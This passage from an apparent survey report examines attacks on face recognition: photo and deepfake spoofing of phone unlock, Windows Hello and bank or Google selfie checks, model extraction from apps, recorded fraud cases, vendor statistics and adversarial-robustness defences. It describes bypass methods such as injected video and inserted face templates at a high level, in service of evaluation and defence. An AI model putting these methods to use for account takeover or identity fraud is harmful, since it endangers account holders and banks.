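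Phones can also pass without depth sensing. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use an ordinary camera but passed the Which? tests, and Speight credits machine learning that meets Class 3, Android's strictest class for biometric unlocking. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones also passed, after the S25 phones had failed. Expensive phones can still fail, as a €1,300 Oppo model did in the Dutch test.

Android restricts the weaker systems, which limits what a thief can do with a phone unlocked this way. Most British banking apps and Google Wallet require a fingerprint or PIN instead, according to Speight, and Biometric Update's *Native smartphone face biometrics can be spoofed, UK consumer groups freaks out* reports that Google requires Class 3 for contactless payments above £45. But the thief can still read messages, look through photographs and open the owner's email, where many other services send password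 resets.

Manufacturers told Which? that they offer face unlock for convenience. Honor said its flat-image system isn't intended for authorising sensitive transactions, and Motorola recommended a PIN, password or pattern for better protection. This is a reasonable defence if buyers know about the limitation. Which? found 27 Motorola and OnePlus models that a photograph could unlock and that gave no adequate warning during set-up. OnePlus disagrees and points to a notice that users must read before they turn the feature on.

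In these tests, a phone fails if a photograph unlocks it even once. The published results don't include the number of attempts or the photo quality needed. They can't be used to estimate how often a street thief would succeed, because the thief may not know whose phone it is or have a suitable photo.

### Infrared cameras and Windows Hello

Windows Hello, Microsoft's face log-in for computers, uses a near-infrared camera, partly to stop fakes on screens. Ordinary screens emit very little infrared light, so a video of the owner on a phone shows up poorly. The German security company SySS nevertheless got past Windows Hello with a modified near-infrared photograph of an authorised user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘Enterprise-Grade’ Face Authentication Fooled By Photo*. Deeg (2018), in *Biometricks*, presented the company's tests on two devices, a Dell laptop with an add-on camera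 and a Microsoft Surface Pro 4.

Hu, Wang and Chang (2025), in *Red Bleed*, then challenged the assumption about screens with a new near-infrared presentation attack on Windows Hello. Microsoft changed the system in April 2025, four months before they presented the attack at a security conference, so that a colour camera also has to see a visible face. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644*, the public record of the flaw behind this change, describes the flaw as a failure to detect or handle adversarial input. Positive Technologies' *Hu Bowen*, an entry in a database of security flaws, credits the paper's first author with finding it, so Microsoft was probably responding to this attack.

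As Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Disabled Windows Hello Facial Recognition in the Dark* noted, the change stopped the face log-in from working in dark rooms, where an infrared camera helps users most.

### A bank, a station and a pair of glasses

Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, tested services already in public use and presented the results at the RSAC conference in San Francisco in March 2026. He opened an account at a real bank for a person who did not exist. ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity reports that the bank's identity check accepted an AI-generated face as a genuine customer. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026*, Moore also used a doctored identity document and got past the liveness check with an injected video. He then closed the account and told the bank about the method, which it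 has since blocked.

This was one account at one unnamed bank, and neither report gives the number of attempts Moore needed or mentions whether other banks turned him away. The test shows that an invented person could pass every check at that bank on that day, including any checks on the document. Eric Huber, a security expert at TD Bank, demonstrated similar methods at the same conference, according to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security*.

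In his second test, at Waterloo station in London, Moore added himself to a face recognition watchlist and walked through the monitored area while software replaced his face with Tom Cruise's. The system did not flag him. According to WeLiveSecurity, the British police also use this system, and anyone looking for Moore on the cameras would have seen Cruise.

However, the software changed Moore's face only in the camera feed. A wanted person walking through a station can't do that without access to the feed. The test shows that a recognition system can accept altered pictures as real, which is a risk if an intruder or a dishonest employee can reach the connection. Neither report includes how reliably the system recognised Moore without the face swap, so even this result has no baseline.

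In the third demonstration, Moore used smart glasses to identify people he looked at. WeLiveSecurity reports that he walked through a public space and received names and social media profiles within seconds, but Biometric Update reports that he walked around his office while a colleague ran a commercial recognition system and passed him the results. Recognising colleagues with another person's help is much easier than naming strangers. In either version, the recognition system worked as intended, and the risk was to the people it identified.

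### Synthetic faces in Google accounts

On 23 July 2026, Google began letting users recover locked accounts with a video of their face. Users first record a reference video while moving their heads as instructed. If they later have trouble signing in, they record another, and Google compares the two (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026, *Introducing selfie for sign-in*). Soon after the launch, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, tried to register a false face.

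Khambholia describes the test in *Red-teaming Google’s new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*. An employee used a company account and followed Google's instructions in front of a laptop, while software replaced the employee's face with another person's in real time. Google accepted the result as the account's reference video. The company tried this twice and succeeded both times.

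Two successes are too few to estimate a success rate. A method that works only 22% of the time would still succeed on both attempts in about one of every twenty such tests. Both attempts also used the same type of laptop and the same browser. Khambholia acknowledges that the result doesn't establish a rate for other accounts, devices or regions. Biometric Update's August 2026 article on the test, *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection*, repeated these limits.

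Reality Defender tested enrolment, where Google has no earlier video to compare with the new one, and did not try to sign in to anyone's account. Gronberg and Forszt's claim about stopping fake photographs and videos is about the later sign-in, where the face must match the saved video as well as move correctly. A stranger can't start by enrolling a face, because users can't add a selfie video while they are locked out, according to Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video*.

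The more plausible danger is that an intruder who has already entered an account, perhaps with a stolen password, adds a face so they can return after the owner changes the password. Khambholia did not test this, and it is not known whether another operator could use the registered face later. The intruder's own face would also match later, so they might not need a synthetic one, but using one would avoid leaving a recording of themselves with Google.

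The demonstrations by Reality Defender and ESET are good evidence that an attack is possible, but they don't reliably show how often it would work. Both companies sell products that would be more attractive if face checks looked weak, so they have little reason to publish failed attempts. Withholding the technical details was responsible, but it also means outsiders can't repeat the tests.

### Copying a network out of an app

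Attackers can often learn more about a product by taking its software apart than by testing it through its camera. Many apps include their own neural networks so that they can work offline and don't have to send pictures to a server. Anyone can then download the app and find the network's file inside. Developers can encrypt the file, but the phone has to decrypt it in memory to use it, and someone who controls the phone may be able to copy it then. Outsiders obtained Apple's NeuralHash in broadly this way.

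An attacker with a copy of the model avoids most of the difficulties of a black-box attack. They can calculate gradients, test millions of images without paying for queries, and keep failed attempts out of the operator's logs. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, knowing only the architecture gave attackers a large advantage, and a copied file also contains the parameters.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their networks at all. Where networks were protected, the researchers could still extract them from 66% of the apps they tried, while the apps were running. The copied networks included commercial ones for face recognition and liveness detection. App developers may have improved their protection since, but they are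 still running a secret program on the attacker's own device.

Some attackers don't need to extract the file. Training a network from scratch is expensive, so developers often take a free public one and fine-tune it, which means adjusting it with their own pictures. The adjusted network keeps much of what the original learned, including its weaknesses. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) identified the public networks most similar to those in ten Android apps and used them to prepare adversarial examples, which worked on all ten apps. Ten is a small sample, but the researchers also examined hundreds of apps and found that many of their networks resembled each other and derived from public ones.

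How useful a copied app is to an attacker depends on where the product makes its decision. If a bank compares faces on its own server, the app contains no comparison network to study, though it may contain one that checks whether the face looks live. An attacker who can modify the app might skip that check and send a result of their own. Banks therefore have good reason to treat any data from a customer's phone as unconfirmed.

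### When the surrounding software fails

Some attacks succeed even though the network makes no mistake. Windows Hello works with external cameras, and researchers at the security company CyberArk exploited this with a manipulated USB camera. DV Hardware's *Security experts trick Windows Hello with infrared picture* reports that the camera sent the computer an infrared picture of the owner, and the computer unlocked. The network correctly recognised the owner, but the system should not have accepted a picture from an untrustworthy device. The attacker still needed a good infrared image of the owner and access to the computer.

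In August 2025, Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German security company ERNW demonstrated an attack on stored face templates at the Black Hat security conference. Someone with administrator rights on a business computer could insert their own face data into another user's Windows Hello record. The computer would then recognise the intruder's real face and log them in as the other user. As in the attendance-machine fraud, a liveness check would not help. Microsoft offers a stricter mode that isolates the face data from administrators, but it requires hardware that many computers lack.

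An intruder with administrator rights already controls much of the machine, so this attack mainly adds access to whatever the other user's log-in opens, such as company files on a network. Door terminals can be easier to reach. In 2024, the security company Kaspersky reported 24 flaws in a ZKTeco terminal that recognises faces and reads QR codes. One flaw let a visitor pass as a registered user by holding up a QR code containing a database command, which the terminal carried out. Others let an intruder on the same network copy stored face data or register a new person.

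These flaws are ordinary programming errors, so a more accurate face network would not have prevented any of the attacks. Unlike the weakness in the networks themselves, the companies could repair the errors with software updates. But a door terminal may hang on a wall for ten years, and an update helps only if someone in the building installs it.

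## Recorded attacks, fraud reports and surveys of practitioners

Researchers usually publish how they got past a phone lock or a bank's identity check, but criminals don't, so outsiders learn about criminals' methods from prosecutions, reports that banks must file, and companies that sell defences. These sources miss a great deal, but they describe enough cases to compare with the attacks that researchers study.

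### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai announced a case against two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, for issuing fake tax invoices. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relays a Chinese newspaper's account of the scheme, which had run since 2018. The group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on the black market and turned the photographs into videos in which the faces blinked and nodded. It fed these videos to a government identity check in place of the phone camera's picture. The check accepted them, so the group's shell company could issue invoices to its clients.

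This was an injection attack. As with the phones that a printed photograph unlocked, the liveness check failed, while the face comparison probably worked as intended.

Prosecutors put the total face value of the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, then about $76.2 million. The group itself gained much less. The Star's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021), a version of the same article, puts the gain at "millions of yuan", and a million yuan was worth about $150,000. The tax authority's loss was probably between these two amounts. If every invoice let its buyer deduct value-added tax at 13%, China's standard rate, the tax at stake was about 65 million yuan, or $10 million.

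Later accounts have exaggerated the case. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. In a fact sheet about the database, MITRE (2023) cites "losses of over $77 million through an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system". AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in another public database, states that the pair collected $77 million and files the case under "Adversarial Example". The newspaper account does not mention any image altered to make a network misidentify a face. A count of adversarial examples based on such databases would therefore include at least one case that probably did not involve one.

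### Stolen faces, disguises and invented people

Others sold the same method as a service. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a Chinese case in which customers uploaded a photograph of someone and a man named only as Zheng animated the face. The customers could then use the animation to get into that person's bank and payment accounts. Photographs matched to identity-card numbers sold for 15 to 20 yuan each, about $2 to $3.

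Some criminals trick victims into recording their own faces. In February 2024, the security company Group-IB described phone malware, aimed mainly at people in Thailand, that posed as a government app and prompted victims to film their faces and photograph their identity cards. The year before, Thailand's central bank had told banks to check customers' faces before larger transfers. Group-IB reports that Thai police confirmed criminals were using such recordings to get into banking apps. A victim in Vietnam who completed a face scan for a fake app lost the equivalent of more than $40,000. Group-IB suspected the same malware was involved but had no proof.

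Hong Kong police said in February 2024 that they had arrested six people over a scheme that used eight lost identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. CNN reported that the group had used deepfakes at least 20 times to imitate the cardholders in face checks. If the true number is close to 20, most of the 144 applications and registrations involved no deepfake.

According to MITRE's ATLAS entry on the case, a New Jersey man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California between October 2020 and December 2021, which led to payments of at least $3.4 million. He used forged driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs, and he wore the matching wig for each selfie. The software correctly found that the licence and selfie showed the same person. Checking the licence against the issuing authority's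 own photograph would have stopped him, but a better face network or liveness check would not have, because he had supplied both pictures, as the attackers did with the dating profiles.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert on deepfakes in November 2024. FinCEN (2024) found that criminals had opened accounts with identities that banks suspected were AI-generated, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. Some combined an AI-generated picture with a real person's stolen details, and others invented the whole identity. Much of the alert concerns forged identity documents, and it does not report separately on cases in which a fake also passed a live face check.

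Banks often discovered the fakes only when they looked at the application again. A reverse image search can sometimes find the customer's portrait in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Hao and colleagues' attack on image search could defeat that check, though the alert doesn't mention anyone trying it.

Facial age checks only estimate how old a face looks, so people can get past them without using anyone's identity. When the UK began enforcing stricter age checks in July 2025, users of the chat service Discord found that its check accepted a realistic video-game character as an adult. Journalists at PC Gamer and The Verge confirmed this by trying it themselves. Other people avoided the checks altogether. Proton, which sells software that makes a user appear to be in another country, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%. Many of these customers were presumably adults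 who didn't want to show their faces to a website, so the figure doesn't measure how many children got through.

### Crimes and exercises in MITRE's ATLAS

ATLAS lists these crimes alongside attacks that testers staged. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes the database, labels the tax fraud an "incident" and *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* an "exercise", because the attackers in the second case were MITRE's own testers. They used an object in front of the camera and methods from research on adversarial examples to make a commercial face identification service misidentify someone. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports on another entry, an injection attack devised by testers at iProov, a British company that sells face verification.

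The entry closest to the laboratory work records a test rather than a crime. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed ATLAS and other collections of "real-world" attacks and grouped the cases by what limits their risk. In one group, academics had attacked real products without malice, and the review found it unclear who else would want to attack them. In another, a real attacker would not have achieved their aim even if the attack had worked.

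### What official figures count

In a 2024 alert, FinCEN reported that suspicious activity reports describing suspected deepfakes had increased from 2023 into 2024, but it gave no number. It asked banks to add a standard phrase to such reports, which would make them easy to count. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* cites the alert and repeats its finding about fraudulent accounts, also without a number.

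Any count of deepfake reports would need a total for comparison. According to Thomson Reuters, American institutions filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, almost 8% more than the year before. Ten thousand reports of deepfakes would be about 0.24% of that. The count could also rise partly because staff who have just learned from the alert what to look for will suspect deepfakes more often.

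The FBI's figures on AI-related fraud don't measure attacks on face checks. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes these as complaints that "contained references" to AI, and most come from people whom a scammer persuaded to send money. Investment scams made up $632 million of the losses, about 71%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI thinks the true numbers may be higher, because victims can't always tell that a scammer used AI. A bank that opens an account for an invented person may never file such a complaint, and the list of the ten costliest crime types from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, has no category for attacks on face checks.

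Even the trend is uncertain. The Treasury's assessment cites more than 9,000 AI-related complaints for the first seven months of 2025, or about 1,300 a month. The full-year total of 22,364 implies about 2,700 a month from August to December. AI-related fraud may have doubled that quickly, or the FBI may have changed how it counted complaints.

### The claim of a 1,151% rise

*Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026), an announcement by the security company iProov, reports about 12.5 times as many injection attacks on iOS, the iPhone operating system, in the second half of 2025 as in the second half of 2024. It also mentions a 14% increase in the first half of 2025 and a 741% increase for the year, but gives no count of attacks, customers or checks.

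The three percentages do allow a partial reconstruction. Suppose that they all refer to iOS, that each compares a period with the same period a year earlier, and that iProov saw a attacks in the first half of 2024 and b in the second. Then

1.14a + 12.51b = 8.41(a + b),

which gives b ≈ 1.77a. The table sets the first half of 2024 to 100.

| Period | Relative number of attacks |
|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 100 |
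| Second half of 2024 | 177 |
| First half of 2025 | 114 |
| Second half of 2025 | about 2,220 |

About 95% of the attacks in 2025 therefore came in the second half of the year, after a first half that was quieter than the six months before it. That looks more like criminals gaining access to a new method than a steady trend. iProov warned in September 2025 that it had found software for such attacks on modified iPhones, according to Biometric Update's *iProov warns of new deepfake injection tool for iOS*.

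The table's percentages still don't show whether the problem is large, because a rise from 10 attacks to 125 gives the same percentage as a rise from 10,000 to 125,000. iProov's own operations centre counts the attacks, so the number also rises when the company gains customers, when its software starts detecting a method it used to miss, or when one gang tries repeatedly. The announcement doesn't separate failed attempts from successful ones, and the count leaves out any attack that iProov's software didn't detect.

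Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance* reports a 1,151% increase in injection attacks "over the last year", without saying that iProov's figure covers only iOS. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* keeps that restriction but treats the 741% as an overall increase, although iProov's wording doesn't make clear whether it is one. *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025), from iProov's competitor Entrust, reports a much smaller yearly rise in injection attacks, of 40%. The two companies have different customers and cover different periods, so their figures may both be correct, but neither shows how fast fraud in general is growing.

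iProov sells protection against the attacks it counts, and the publishers who report the count have something to sell as well. Biometric Update's *Injection Attack Detection Market Report and Buyers Guide* (2026) forecasts 122 million injection attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028, along with over 4 billion checks for them a year. If the last two figures describe the same year, the guide expects as many as one check in thirteen to meet an attack. A buyer should ask how the publisher arrived at that. Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium said at a webinar hosted by iProov that people should challenge every vendor's claims. He was talking about accuracy, but the advice applies equally to threat statistics.

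### The argument that attackers take cheaper routes

None of the criminals in these cases is known to have calculated a change to an image. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that this is normal, because attackers want money or access and choose the easiest way to get it, while researchers mostly study one difficult method. The group included people from industry and universities. The idea grew out of a 2022 seminar where some industry participants kept repeating that "real attackers guess".

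The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the network was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to review. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that fraudsters have used for decades.

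This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks because the sample contained only pages that the network had classified with low confidence. A page optimised until the network rated it harmless with high confidence would not have reached the reviewers. The sample could have included a page whose maker stopped altering it as soon as the classification changed, but the researchers report none.

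Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many attempts. The decision depends on all the layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't see how each small change affects a score. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise. At Amazon's price for face comparisons, the 288 extra queries would have cost 29 cents, much less than an hour of a specialist's time. Researchers nevertheless tend to measure the effort of an attack in queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none included labour.

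The title of their paper is stronger than their conclusion. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, still cites them for the claim that there is no concrete evidence that intruders have used gradients.

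The face recognition cases fit the argument well, for a reason specific to faces. Wu and Zhou did not need an adversarial example because a bought photograph already matched. The man in the wigs did not need one either, because he appeared in both pictures. They had to look live or forge a document, and cheap tools were enough.

Papers on attacks against image classifiers claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that these attacks work less well on real cloud services and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. This finding may not apply to face comparison, where Huang's transfer attack worked on three commercial services without querying them first.

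### Unrecorded attacks, falling costs and closing routes

One objection to this argument is that successful evasion leaves no record, and the cases partly support it. The tax fraud ran for about two years before the prosecution, and banks often found AI-generated customers only on a second look. Even after finding a fraudulent account, an investigator may have no reason to check the selfie for a faint pattern, and the bank may have deleted the image.

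Six criminal or evasive schemes with a known method are also too few to rule much out. Suppose that one in ten successful attacks used a calculated image and that investigators recognised every method equally well. The chance that none of six cases involved one would be

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

It would take 29 cases to bring that below 5%, and more if investigators overlook calculated images more often than crude fakes. The records therefore can't rule out attacks with calculated images, but they show that attackers have got through without them. That is enough reason for a bank with a limited budget to start by defending against the methods known to have worked.

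A second reply is that attacks become easier over time. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), which deals with malware, points out that software can compute adversarial examples automatically and in large numbers. Once someone has packaged the method, others can use it without understanding it. This has already happened outside crime. Fawkes, a free program released by University of Chicago researchers in 2020, uses a gradient calculation to alter people's photographs and protect them from face recognition. People have downloaded it hundreds of thousands of times.

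The price gap may already have closed for face checks. Using Paik and Hwang's master faces on 10,000 accounts would cost a little over $1 per matched account, less than Zheng's customers paid for a photograph. But master faces require a great many log-in attempts, whereas a thief with a photograph can choose a rich victim and try once. Both methods still have to get past the liveness check. Generated video has also become cheaper, so falling costs don't particularly favour calculated images.

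The third reply is that easy methods of attack will stop working as other defences improve, leaving attackers with the difficult ones. The Thai malware appeared after banks began to check faces, and iProov's figures suggest that criminals started to attack iPhones in earnest once they had the means. Attackers do adapt, but so far they have moved from one easy method to another, such as asking victims to film themselves.

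Calculated changes to an image might become useful to criminals as banks add networks that look for traces of generated video, because a criminal who has the right face will still need to fool the network. Cao and colleagues' experiment with coloured light on printed portraits was an attack of this kind, though it worked without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker can try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients. People who degraded forbidden pictures until a filter let them through would be doing a crude version of this by hand, and an investigator who looked only for gradient calculations would miss them.

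### Whether firms test for such attacks

Few surveys cover the people who build and run these systems, and the most detailed ones are old. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In 2022, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners in Europe, who often confused attacks on a model with ordinary security problems such as stolen passwords. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners in the same period. When asked about defending models, one respondent replied "Why do so?", which became the title of an early version of their paper.

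The 28 organisations and 15 interviewees were small convenience samples and do not represent industry as a whole. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI and compared their answers with what researchers assume. Every type of attack it considered was possible in some of the systems the practitioners described. But researchers often assume that attackers have information outsiders seldom have, which supports part of Apruzzese and colleagues' case.

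In a 2024 survey for the UK government of 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, nearly half had no security practices specific to AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition.

That question covers much more than adversarial examples. Many respondents were probably thinking of chatbots and of staff who paste confidential text into them. They were also describing their own organisations, and few executives like to admit having no process. A bank that uses a supplier's face comparison service could truthfully answer yes because someone had read the supplier's security questionnaire, even if nobody had ever tested the service with an altered face image.

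## Hardening measures and the evidence that they work

A bank that wants its face check to withstand altered images can change the network or the service around it. Researchers have tested changes to networks for years, mostly on small pictures of animals and vehicles. They have tested changes to the service much less, although some would probably have stopped past crimes.

### Training on attacked pictures

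Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to change the network. In ordinary training, developers look for parameters θ that make the average loss, a measure of error, as low as possible on the training pictures. In adversarial training, they look for parameters that keep the loss low even when every picture contains the most harmful change allowed:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

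Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and the maximum covers all allowed changes δ. Developers alternate between attacking the current network to find a δ for each picture and adjusting θ so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues.

The network keeps changing during adversarial training, so developers have to rerun the attack each time they use a picture. If an attack takes ten gradient steps, each update needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one, and a week of training becomes about eleven weeks on the same computers.

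RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures they still label correctly when the attacker knows the network fully. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. Madry and colleagues' 2018 network scores 44.04% under attack, and the best network in April 2026 scored 73.71%. The newer network is much larger, and its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 for each of the 50,000 real training pictures in CIFAR-10.

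An attacker can still fool this network on about 21% of the pictures it would otherwise label correctly. The April 2026 leaderboard had no entry published after 2024, though researchers may have stopped submitting results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 percentage points for a small network that had already gone through adversarial training.

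These results don't carry over directly to faces. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, whereas a face network has to tell apart people it has never seen. Larger pictures were also easier to attack in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments. The closest equivalent for faces is Tremoço and colleagues' 2025 challenge, in which the attacks fooled the winning system 30.84% of the time overall and raised its equal error rate from 4.11% to 25.93%. Those were transfer attacks, so an attacker with full knowledge of the system would probably do better. The winner relied on blurring, and the one adversarially trained entry was too inaccurate to be informative.

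### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on new defences rarely show how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, because they leave out the accuracy of a comparable network without the defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up that figure for nearly all of 186 adversarially trained networks. The table gives averages for three tests, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures.

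| Test and limit on changes | Networks | Correct, unaltered pictures | Correct, attacked pictures | Accuracy lost against a network of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. Using only exact matches, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points. The ImageNet comparisons are all exact. Only two of the 186 networks did better on ordinary pictures than their counterparts, both by less than half a point.

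The best hardened networks lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures, but the size of the loss depends on which ordinary network they are compared with. The top network on the leaderboard labels 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, 1.1 percentage points less than the leaderboard's ordinary network and 5.8 points less than the best ordinary network of any design. The 1.1-point gap understates the loss from hardening, because the leaderboard's ordinary network is smaller than the top network and was trained without synthetic pictures.

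At a bank, this loss of accuracy would mean more wrongly refused customers, more false matches, or both. NIST allows only 1 refusal in 100 genuine comparisons, which leaves little room for more errors. There is even less reason to accept the loss in a photo library, since hardly anyone gains by attacking one.

### Cleaning or rejecting suspicious images

Developers can also leave the face network unchanged and process the image first, either removing the attacker's changes or rejecting the image. In the 2025 challenge, one team passed every picture through a neural network built to restore damaged images. The team did worse overall than the winner, which used a simple blur, but its face network was much less accurate on unaltered faces, so the result doesn't show that blurring removes more of the attack. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that cleaning every image can make a system refuse more genuine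 users, and describe methods that clean only images already flagged as altered.

The challenge's winning detector was a small network that learned to recognise each of ten attacks separately. The same team entered another version, with a different threshold and training length, that missed 0.16% of attacks instead of 0.19% but wrongly flagged 16.98% of clean images instead of 3.47%. Among a million honest applicants and 10,000 attacks, the second version would catch three more attacks and flag about 135,000 more honest applicants.

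### A guarantee from added noise

The defences described so far are supported only by test results, so a better attack may defeat them. But randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The service makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

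Let p be a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. As *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out, the service gives no answer if p is not above one half. Otherwise, no change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28.

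The formula works because changing the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the change has length r, the winning answer's share can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that this guarantee is tight, meaning that nobody can promise a larger radius from p and σ alone. The method works with any network, including very large ones.

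For a bank, the two possible answers are accept and reject. Suppose that σ is 0.25 and that the network rejects at least 90% of the noisy copies of an impostor's photograph. Then R is about 0.32, and no smaller change can get the photograph accepted. Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a 112 × 112 colour face, a change of that length is

0.32 / √37,632 ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.4 of one brightness step out of 255. A change of 2 steps at every value has a length of about 1.5, far outside the guarantee, though a person would probably not notice it.

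Increasing the number of noisy copies doesn't close this gap. Suppose the service makes 100,000 copies, all of them get the same answer, and the service accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of overestimating p. It can then claim a p of 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. A radius of 1.5 would take about seven billion copies. Adding more noise would enlarge the radius, but at σ = 1 the typical noise is as large as the difference between black and white, and few faces would remain recognisable. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed networks.

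Stickers and glasses also fall outside the guarantee, because a pattern that covers 1% of the values and changes each by half the brightness range has a length of about 9.7. The guarantee applies to the picture the service receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the altered picture lies well inside the region that the network accepts, the service can certify the wrong answer. These examples support the claim in the full title of *Position* (2025) that certified robustness "Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

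### Why published defences failed

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective. Attack papers have broken eight to thirteen defences at a time, because breaking just one is no longer considered a research contribution.

The defence had often hidden the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, if a program rounds colour values before recognition, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the calculated gradient is zero and a standard attack stops. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, prepare the image on another network, or try changes without using gradients. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

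On the leaderboard, a 2020 defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer scored 18.50% in the standard test and 7.40% after testers added random restarts and a method that needs no gradients. Four other published defences on the leaderboard score below 2%. According to *Auto-ART*, a re-test of more than 50 defended networks with a fixed set of four attacks often gave results more than 10 points below the original claims.

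Fixed sets of attacks miss some failures too. The table shows two additions to adversarially trained networks. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, and the other replaces part of the network with a system of equations designed to be stable. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures are robust accuracies from RobustBench.

| Addition and test | Original network | With the addition, standard attacks | With the addition, strongest known attack |
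|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, best network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable equations, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

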